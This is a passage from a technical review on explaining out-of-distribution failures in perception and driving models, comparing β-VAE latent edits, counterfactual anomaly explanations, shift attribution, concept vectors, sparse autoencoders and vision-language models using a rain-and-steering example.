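This is good evidence that editing a structured code can estimate what a corruption does to a particular model. Corruptions differ in how much they affect a model, so knowing which one is present would not be enough. OpenVLA failed in 96% of episodes with a shifted viewpoint and 39% with a different table. For several pairs of corruptions, the risk model also predicted that removing both would help OpenVLA far more than the sum of the gains from removing each alone, as in the invented case where either factor is enough to cause failure.

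However, the measured effects are differences between average failure rates, so the comparison tests the typical effect of fog, not its effect in a single episode. One of the training losses also pulls the predicted risk after an edit towards the average risk of episodes without that corruption, which is close to the quantity in the table. The risk model also learned from labelled examples of all six corruptions, whereas a monitor that encounters 60% rain for the first time has no labelled examples of it.

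The risk model was also poor at predicting failures that the six corruptions did not cause. Given a single frame, it predicted failures with an AUROC of about 0.92 in corrupted episodes but between 0.49 and 0.72 in clean ones.

In a demonstration on a real robot arm, the researchers introduced a distracting object, blur, fog and near-darkness in turn. The risk model attributed a small effect to the object and large effects to the fog and darkness. Once the lighting was corrected, the predicted risk fell and the arm completed its task. This was only one run, but it tested a change to the lighting itself rather than to a number representing it.

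### How a decoded image can mislead

The most obvious problem with the reset test is that a β-VAE produces blurry images. If the decoder loses a faint lane marking, the steering may fail on every decoded image, regardless of the rain setting. The control reveals this problem when the steering does worse on the reconstruction than on the original image, but it can't fix it. A sharper decoder helps only partly, because if the rain hid the marking from the camera, the code may contain no trace of it, in which case no decoder can reliably restore it.

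Entangled edits are harder to notice. If lowering the "rain" dimension also brightens the image, the steering may recover because of the added brightness. Engineers could run separate rain and brightness predictors on the edited image to check that the rain decreased and the brightness did not change. They could also make edits of similar size in unrelated dimensions and see whether those improve the steering just as much.

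Sankaranarayanan, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022) add a measure of the encoder's uncertainty in *Semantic uncertainty intervals for disentangled latent spaces*. They worked with StyleGAN, an image generator whose latent space has separate directions for properties such as hair colour. Their encoder outputs an interval for each factor, and they decode the two ends of one interval while holding the other factors fixed. An engineer who saw a wide interval for rain would know that the encoder's estimate of how much rain to remove is uncertain.

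At their usual setting, the intervals contain at least 90% of the true latent values, averaged over both images and factors, with high probability. With ten factors, this guarantee could therefore hold even if the rain interval missed every time. The guarantee also requires new images to resemble the calibration images, and an OOD image may not. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover disentanglement.

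Inputs outside the training range can also make the test inconclusive. If the encoder represents 75% rain as 48%, even the unedited reconstruction shows rain within the training range, so the steering may recover in this control. Resetting the rain at least moves the code towards values in the training data. But if the brightness is still unusual, the decoder has to generate a combination that wasn't in that data, which ordinary decoders often get wrong.

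Finally, the edited picture may be OOD for the steering network, which was trained on camera images rather than decoder output. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) addresses the same objection to explanations made by deleting words from a text. It proposes training the model on texts with most of the words removed, so that such inputs are no longer OOD. An engineer could likewise train the steering network on reconstructions, but that would produce a different network, and an explanation of its errors might not apply to the one involved in the crash.

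*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses an edit that needs no disentangled code. The edit removes from the camera image an object that a driving model gave as a reason for its action. The model is then rerun, and the change in its planned path is reported relative to the change from blanking the camera. The reset test could use the same scale, since a 1° change in steering means more if blanking the camera changes steering by 2° than if it does so by 20°. An image editor that removed rain convincingly could also replace the decoder.

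### Changing the factor itself

In a simulator, an engineer can change one factor without using the decoder, for example by replaying the same stretch of road with the rain at 40% instead of 60% and everything else unchanged. One of the CARLA tests by Ramakrishna and colleagues came close to this, because the steering went wrong at the moment the brightness jumped. This timing is better evidence for premise 5 than anything their latent code provided.

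If two simulated drives start out differing only in the rain, their images will differ in other ways once the steering differs, because the car is then in a different place. Giving the network images from the same recorded positions in both versions isolates the rain's effect on each steering value, while full drives show whether the car would have crashed. To explain a failure on a real road, someone has to rebuild the scene in the simulator, and simulated rain may not affect the network in the same way as real rain.

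Researchers could also use simulators to test the reset method. They would edit the rain dimension for many images on which the system failed, rerun the same scenes with less rain, and count how often the two methods give the same result. Neither Ramakrishna and colleagues nor Rahiminasab and colleagues ran this comparison.

A robot can sometimes intervene on the real world instead. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) addresses the problem that two different faults can trigger the same reliability test. It uses a causal model to predict the test results under each possible fault and each action. A car could apply the idea by running its wipers, which clear rain from the windscreen but not dirt from the lens behind it.

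### Counterfactual versions of an anomaly

Other methods edit an unusual input until an anomaly detector classifies it as normal. The difference between the original and this counterfactual is meant to explain why the detector flagged the original. In the driving example, these methods would explain the monitor's decision, not the steering network's.

Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, generate several counterfactuals for each anomaly. In one experiment, the normal images were red digits and 1s of any colour. A green 7 was therefore anomalous, and their generator could turn it into a red 7 or a green 1. A heatmap of the same 7 highlighted its horizontal bar but didn't show that the colour was also unusual.

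The generator takes the image, a target anomaly score and a concept number, here 0 or 1. It is trained to produce realistic images that reach the target score with small changes. A second network is trained to predict the concept number from the original and edited images, which pushes the generator towards a different kind of edit for each concept.

Liznerski and colleagues measured whether the results looked normal, realistic and distinct. On the coloured digits, their best detector had an AUROC of 0.556 between normal images and counterfactuals, so it barely separated the two. The second network identified the concept number 99.4% of the time. The two edits therefore differ consistently, but this doesn't show that one changes only the colour and the other only the digit. The true factors were known in this experiment, but the researchers compared the edits with them only by eye. With another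 detector, some edits changed both colour and digit when one change would have been enough.

An edit can also faithfully explain a bad detector. Liznerski and colleagues trained a classifier with blue digits as its only anomalies. Its AUROC on all anomalies was 0.75, compared with 0.98 for a detector trained on a broad set of outliers. The classifier's counterfactuals for the other colours didn't look normal to a person, which exposed its bias towards blue.

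In *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2023) divide the features into those that help to tell the training classes apart and the rest, then change one group at a time. If the training set contains red triangles and blue circles, a purple hexagon first becomes a blue hexagon and then a blue circle. A large change in one step suggests that the features changed in that step made the input OOD.

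The researchers tested the method on five tabular medical and chemical datasets, measuring how far each counterfactual had moved and how normal it looked. On diabetes data, the AUROC between real data and counterfactuals was 0.052, against 0.364 for the best competing method. The researchers count lower values as better, but 0.052 means that a counterfactual looked more normal than a real sample about 95% of the time. The method optimised the same likelihoods used in the score, and may have pushed points towards the peak of the distribution, where few real samples lie.

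They didn't check whether the method identified the right group of features as the cause. A 2024 University of Bristol thesis, *Representation learning for OOD detection and explanation*, also applies the approach to images and again evaluates realism, reporting more realistic counterfactuals than the baselines. For the car, two groups would be too coarse anyway, because neither rain nor brightness determines the correct steering on a straight road, so both would probably fall into the group of other features.

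### Explaining a drop in accuracy

Attribution methods for whole datasets do examine the model that fails. Zhang and colleagues compute Shapley values, which require estimates of how accurate the model would be if only some of the shifts had happened. They get these estimates by reweighting the original data. For example, if 5% of the original images and 20% of the new ones have a rain level near 50%, each of those original images gets a weight of 4.

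Reweighting doesn't work for rain outside the training range, because no old image shows 60% rain and the formula would divide by zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that every value in the new data was possible in the old data. Their method can explain a drop in performance caused by familiar rain becoming more frequent, but not one caused by the unfamiliar rain that an OOD monitor is supposed to detect. It also requires a known causal graph in which every variable is observed.

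Within those limits, they checked their attributions against known causes. They changed the frequencies of one to six attributes, such as glasses or smiling, in artificially generated faces and compared the largest attributions with the true changes. The method was always right for one change, 72% accurate for two and 85–93% accurate for three to six. The high scores for many changes are less impressive because picking six of the nine attributes at random would get about 67% right.

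For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error between two regions to a shift in patients' ages. The researchers then retrained the model with more data on older patients, which reduced the increase in error by 36.6%. They had created part of the age shift themselves, so they knew it was real.

Later work has extended the approach more than it has tested it. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, applied it to a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. When the hospital changed, the method attributed 6.5% ± 9.1% to the imaging and 2.6% ± 5.8% to the way experts had marked the lesions. Imaging was expected to have the larger share, but the spreads exceed the averages, and the researchers leave tests against known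 causes to future work. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) includes a more direct check, which applies only part of a shift and measures how well the attributions predict the resulting change in performance.

The same shift can also have different causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that records less activity, either because people listen less or because a database error has replaced some counts with zeros. Reweighting, which assumes a real change in behaviour, misjudged the model's F1 score by 0.01 when people were listening less and by 0.16 when the database error was the cause. In the database case, assuming no change at all gave a smaller error of 0.09. Similarly, dusk and a faulty exposure setting could both darken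 a camera image and produce the same brightness code, but they would need different fixes.

Rain may account for most of a month's extra errors even if glare caused the crash under investigation. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) narrows the search to subgroups where a model's performance fell sharply, and *ShapShift* (2026) uses subgroups to explain changes in a model's predictions. A subgroup such as rainy drives at dusk is more specific to the crash than a monthly average, but its failures can still have different causes.

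## Concept-based and sparse features as alternatives

The perception model's internal features might explain its failures better than the latent variables of a β-VAE monitor, which doesn't use those features. Several methods have been proposed for extracting interpretable features from the model. Most are designed to explain why an OOD detector raised an alarm, which differs slightly from identifying the factor that changed.

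### Concept vectors

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, start from a trained image classifier and an OOD detector that uses its features. They search for concept vectors, directions in the classifier's feature space that a person could recognise, such as "stripe". The dot product of an image's features with a concept vector gives its concept score. A small network, g, then rebuilds the features from the concept scores alone. If the detector works almost as well on the rebuilt features, the concepts contain most of the information it uses. The measure of this is

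completeness = (AUROC with rebuilt features − 0.5) / (AUROC with original features − 0.5)

If rebuilding lowers the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.88, for example, completeness is 0.38/0.40, or 0.95. Training also pushes apart the concept scores of accepted and flagged images, which requires an auxiliary set of OOD images.

The study tested five detectors on a classifier for 50 kinds of animal, using photographs of places as the OOD images. Concepts learned only to explain the classifier had a completeness of 0.67 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 for concepts learned to account for the detector as well. Features that explain a model's ordinary predictions may therefore leave out much of what makes an input unusual.

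The method compares each image's scores on the most important concepts with the average scores for ordinary images of the predicted class. For images classified as collies, the key concepts were "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". The detector missed one OOD photograph because its fur score was as high as a real collie's. The photograph did contain fur, so an engineer could understand the mistake.

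When the detector raises an alarm, the explanation is mostly a list of missing features. In the driving example, a low score for "clear lane markings" could result from rain, glare or worn paint. Such a list is easier to understand than an OOD score alone, but it doesn't identify the factor behind the alarm.

High completeness also doesn't mean that each concept has a single meaning. Replacing two concept vectors with their sum and difference leaves completeness unchanged, because g can undo the mixing. Choi and colleagues add a training term that favours distinct concepts, but they did no user study to check whether people understand the result.

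### Foreground and background

Ding and Pang (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Disentangled Foreground and Background Features*, find the pixels that contributed most to the classifier's score for the correct class and treat the rest of the image as background. Then they train a network to label every pixel either with one of the original classes or as background. Pooling over the whole image gives the usual class scores plus one background score.

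The table shows results for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Each figure is the share of OOD images missed when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images, so lower is better.

| OOD images | Class scores only | Background score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64% | 89% | 54% |
| House numbers | 37% | 27% | 25% |
| Places | 75% | 27% | 49% |
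| Textures | 39% | 1% | 7% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection and have similar backgrounds, so the background score is nearly useless for telling them apart. It works much better on places and textures. The two scores together could therefore roughly show where an image is unusual, but the method adds them into a single OOD score, which discards that information. On places and textures, the sum also detects OOD images less well than the background score alone.

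Even if an engineer kept the scores separate, they would identify a region of the image, not a factor. Rain, for example, affects both the car ahead and the road behind it. The OOD datasets also differ from the training images in many ways at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing only the background would leave the class scores unchanged.

### Prototypes

*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) keeps the VAE but organises its latent space around prototypes. Each class has one prototype, a point in the latent space, and the model assigns an image to the class with the nearest prototype. The OOD score combines the distances to the prototypes with the reconstruction error. The decoder can turn a prototype into an image that shows what the model has learned as a typical example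 of the class.

The method did best on simple images. With handwritten digits as the ordinary data, its AUROC was 99.9% on similar OOD images and 100% on very different ones. With CIFAR-100, these figures fell to 65.3% and 74.2%. The model also classified 48.8% of ordinary CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with about 77% for several competing methods.

The researchers also tested it on images from a camera on a commuter train, where it had to separate people and trains from false detections. The best AUROC was 88.8%. They attribute this good result partly to the small variation in viewing angle, weather and lighting. The result is therefore weak evidence for a rain monitor, which has to work when these factors vary.

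A prototype represents a whole class, so a large distance from the "train" prototype could be due to fog, an odd viewing angle or an unfamiliar locomotive. Prototypes for light and moderate rain would be more useful to a monitor. In a latent dimension reserved for rain, they would work much like the Gaussian mixture of the logic-based VAE, which also needs training images grouped by rain level.

### Sparse autoencoders

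A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from the activations of an already trained network, the numbers that one of its layers computes for each image. It normally has many more latent dimensions than there are activations to describe, but only a few are active for any one image. It approximates the list of activations h as

h ≈ b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a learned direction in activation space, and sᵢ is the strength of latent i, which is zero for most images. A top-k SAE enforces this directly by keeping the k largest strengths and setting the others to zero. Researchers hope that each direction will then represent one recognisable feature.

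The SAE in *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) expands 768 activations into 7,680 latents, of which 128 are active per image. The β-VAE of Ramakrishna and colleagues compresses each camera image into 30 dimensions, all of which can be non-zero for any image.

An SAE trained on the steering network's activations would have a clear advantage over a β-VAE, because it wouldn't respond to some image changes that have no effect on the steering. If rain doesn't change the activations of a layer through which all the image information passes, it can't change the steering, and a monitor that uses those activations won't flag it. However, a change in the activations doesn't prove that rain caused the error, since the change may not affect the output.

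The impossibility theorem for unlabelled data doesn't apply directly to sparse codes. It assumes factors with a joint density, and a latent that is exactly zero for most images doesn't have one. Mixing latents also tends to destroy sparsity, because one active latent becomes several. Preferring sparse codes can therefore rule out many of the mixtures that an ordinary VAE can't distinguish from the true factors.

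This doesn't guarantee that the surviving latents are the factors. Two worlds with different factors could produce the same images and class labels, and training would give the same SAE in both. The perception model's labels add some information, but not about every factor in every scene. For example, the correct steering angle on a straight road doesn't depend on the rain.

Sparse latents may also divide the scene inconveniently. One latent might respond only to rain at dusk, like an entry in the nine-entry code discussed earlier. Brightness has some value in every image, so an SAE might use separate latents for dark, ordinary and bright scenes. Extreme brightness might then not appear as an extreme value of any single latent, and an engineer would have to find all the relevant latents among thousands.

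### Class activation profiles

Using images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Oh and colleagues trained their SAE on a vision transformer, a type of image classifier that summarises each image in a single list of activations. They then averaged the SAE codes of each class's training images to get that class's activation profile. Ordinary images in a class strongly activated a small set of core latents. OOD images that the classifier assigned to the same class activated these latents more weakly and more evenly.

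To score a new image, the method takes the core latents of the predicted class, rescales the image's activations and the class profile so that each adds up to 1, and computes the KL divergence between them. Suppose a class has three core latents with the profile (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and an image has (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The score is

0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.17

The rescaling removes overall strength, so an image with the class's usual proportions but half the usual strength would score zero. The score therefore uses only part of the difference that the researchers found.

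On five OOD datasets, the method missed an average of 41.0% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. This was the lowest rate among 13 methods, and the next lowest was 43.4%. Its average AUROC was 87.3%, just below the highest, 87.6%. With a Swin transformer, a different architecture, it missed 44.0%, and two existing methods did better.

Oh and colleagues' method can show that an image has the wrong pattern for a plant pot, but nobody has checked whether the individual latents responsible stand for leaves, lighting or anything else a person could name.

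### Perturbing a class concept

Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, intervene on the classifier instead of only reading its activations. For each class, they take the 20 SAE latents with the highest average activation and sum their directions into one class vector. For a new image, they add a multiple of the predicted class's vector to the final layer's activations and measure how much the score for that class changes. A large change suggests the image is OOD.

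This works because the network rescales its activations before computing the class scores, so strengthening a direction that already dominates has little effect. As a simplified example, suppose the class vector is (1, 0) and the network rescales every activation to length 1. Adding the vector to (10, 0) leaves the rescaled result at (1, 0). Adding it to (0, 10) changes the rescaled result from (0, 1) to about (0.1, 0.995), so the component that supports the class rises by about 0.1.

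The method was tested on medical images, with some diseases or tissue types treated as OOD. The table compares its AUROC with that of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the class averages, relative to the features' usual spread.

| Images | Class perturbation | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 93.67% | 90.24% |
| Histopathology (tissue samples) | 95.28% | 93.53% |
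| Endoscopy | 79.58% | 84.10% |

Chhetri and colleagues attribute the poor endoscopy result to the small dataset. It had only 2,400 training images, compared with more than 60,000 for each of the others, and the SAE learned less useful concepts even though they had pretrained it on a larger endoscopy collection.

A clinical expert also examined groups of images that strongly activated particular latents. The expert recognised shared features such as the pyloric opening (the outlet of the stomach) and noted that they were missing from the OOD image shown with each group. But the researchers had selected the ordinary images for their high activations, and the OOD images because the classifier was confident about them despite almost no activation. The expert's review therefore shows that some latents match visible anatomy, but not how many do or how often an OOD image lacks the expected features.

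The score combines 20 latents, so it doesn't show which one mattered, and a missing pyloric opening doesn't show what the image contains instead. A similar intervention could be more useful for the car. None of these studies tried it, but an engineer who knew which latents responded to rain could subtract those latents' contribution from the steering network's activations and see whether the steering recovered. Unlike the reset test with a β-VAE, this wouldn't require decoding an image, although the edited activations might themselves be OOD for the later layers.

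### Labelling the latents

The last layer of a classifier may be a poor place to detect rain, because the weather usually doesn't affect which object is in the picture. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on several layers of a vision transformer and plotted the codes of ordinary and artificially corrupted photographs in two dimensions. In the final layer, the two groups largely overlapped. In earlier layers, the corrupted images were easier to separate and clustered by type of corruption.

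This is the most encouraging result for using sparse features to name a factor. An engineer with a few labelled examples of each corruption could perhaps identify the corruption in a new image from its nearest cluster. But the evidence is a plot, with no measurement of how often this would be correct. The plot also doesn't show whether each corruption corresponds to a single latent.

The detector compares an image's SAE codes with the average codes of its predicted class and averages the similarity over the layers. On datasets with unfamiliar content, it averaged an AUROC of 92.4% with the transformer, compared with 89.4% for the best competing method. With ResNet-50, an older architecture, the lead was only 0.3 points.

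Karmacharya and colleagues also used a vision-language model (VLM) to label each latent by describing what the training images that most strongly activated it had in common. They then had a VLM judge whether the labels of the most active latents fitted new images. The labels fitted ordinary images more often than OOD ones, and the gap was larger in later layers. They caution that a mismatch in a late layer may come from a difference that arose earlier in the network.

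The mismatch helps to detect OOD images but makes them harder to explain, because the labels are least reliable on those images. The labels come from ordinary training images, so a condition absent from training has no label. If the training images included no storms, for example, a storm would have to activate latents labelled for something else.

### Asking a vision-language model

A VLM can also name the conditions in an image directly, without a latent code. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested this for automated driving in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a vehicle is supposed to work. They collected 2,320 images of 232 conditions, including road markings, signs and 12 kinds of weather, and tested whether four VLMs could identify the conditions without additional training.

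The best prompts defined the conditions, divided them among five specialist roles and had the model reason before answering. The weather role had to distinguish light, moderate and heavy precipitation. If the steering network had trained only in light and moderate rain, the answer "heavy rain" would identify the responsible factor.

On these images, the researchers measured only recall, the share of images for which the VLM named the one labelled condition. They did not count any other conditions it named wrongly, although a monitor that reports both rain and glare when only the rain is unusual gives a misleading explanation. Most of the images also showed daytime scenes with the labelled condition clearly visible, which makes them an easier test than a storm at dusk would be.

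VLMs have training distributions of their own. *OODBench* (2026) gives the example of a cake-shaped skateboard, which a VLM may misidentify or ignore because it looks so unlike ordinary skateboards. Heavy rain may cause fewer problems because it is common in web photographs, but the benchmark doesn't test this, since it doesn't include severe weather or low light.

Other methods use vision-language models to describe how two sets of images differ. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) uses the model CLIP to score each image against a large pool of written attributes, such as "hand-drawn". Subtracting one dataset's average scores from another's gives a verbal description of the shift between them.

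*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) has a VLM propose the descriptions itself. The VLM is given 20 cropped images from each set and suggests ten differences. This is repeated twice with new samples. A second model then scores every image in both sets against each suggestion and ranks the suggestions by how well they separate the sets.

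They tested this on pairs of sets with a known difference. On pairs of image sets from driving datasets, sorted using existing annotations, the top suggestion had an accuracy of 56%, and the best of the top five had 78%. Some of these differences are hard even for people to see, such as whether a stationary car is parked or has stopped with a driver inside. Accuracy stayed stable when half of the images in each set were unrelated to the difference, but fell quickly as that share rose further. In one dataset, only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances, so the method would probably miss a difference that rare.

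Truetsch and colleagues also compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston. The suggested differences included work vests and construction zones, and the researchers found supporting evidence for all of the top eight. But some of those eight had AUROCs of only about 0.54, so even if they were true of a set as a whole, they barely helped to tell which city a particular image came from.

An engineer could apply the same method to images on which the steering failed and images on which it worked. If "heavy rain" ranked highest, it would be a useful hypothesis about the failures in general. The link would still be a correlation, and the engineer would need to change the rain to find out whether it caused a particular crash.

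None of these studies compares how well its features and a disentangled code identify a known factor. CARLA would suit such a comparison because it records the true rain and brightness. Researchers could give the same images to a β-VAE, a logic-based VAE, an SAE on the steering network, a VLM and a network trained to predict rain, then count how often each one identifies the factor that was out of range. The VLM's training data probably includes heavy rain, so its result would show whether it is useful in practice, but not whether it can extrapolate beyond that data.
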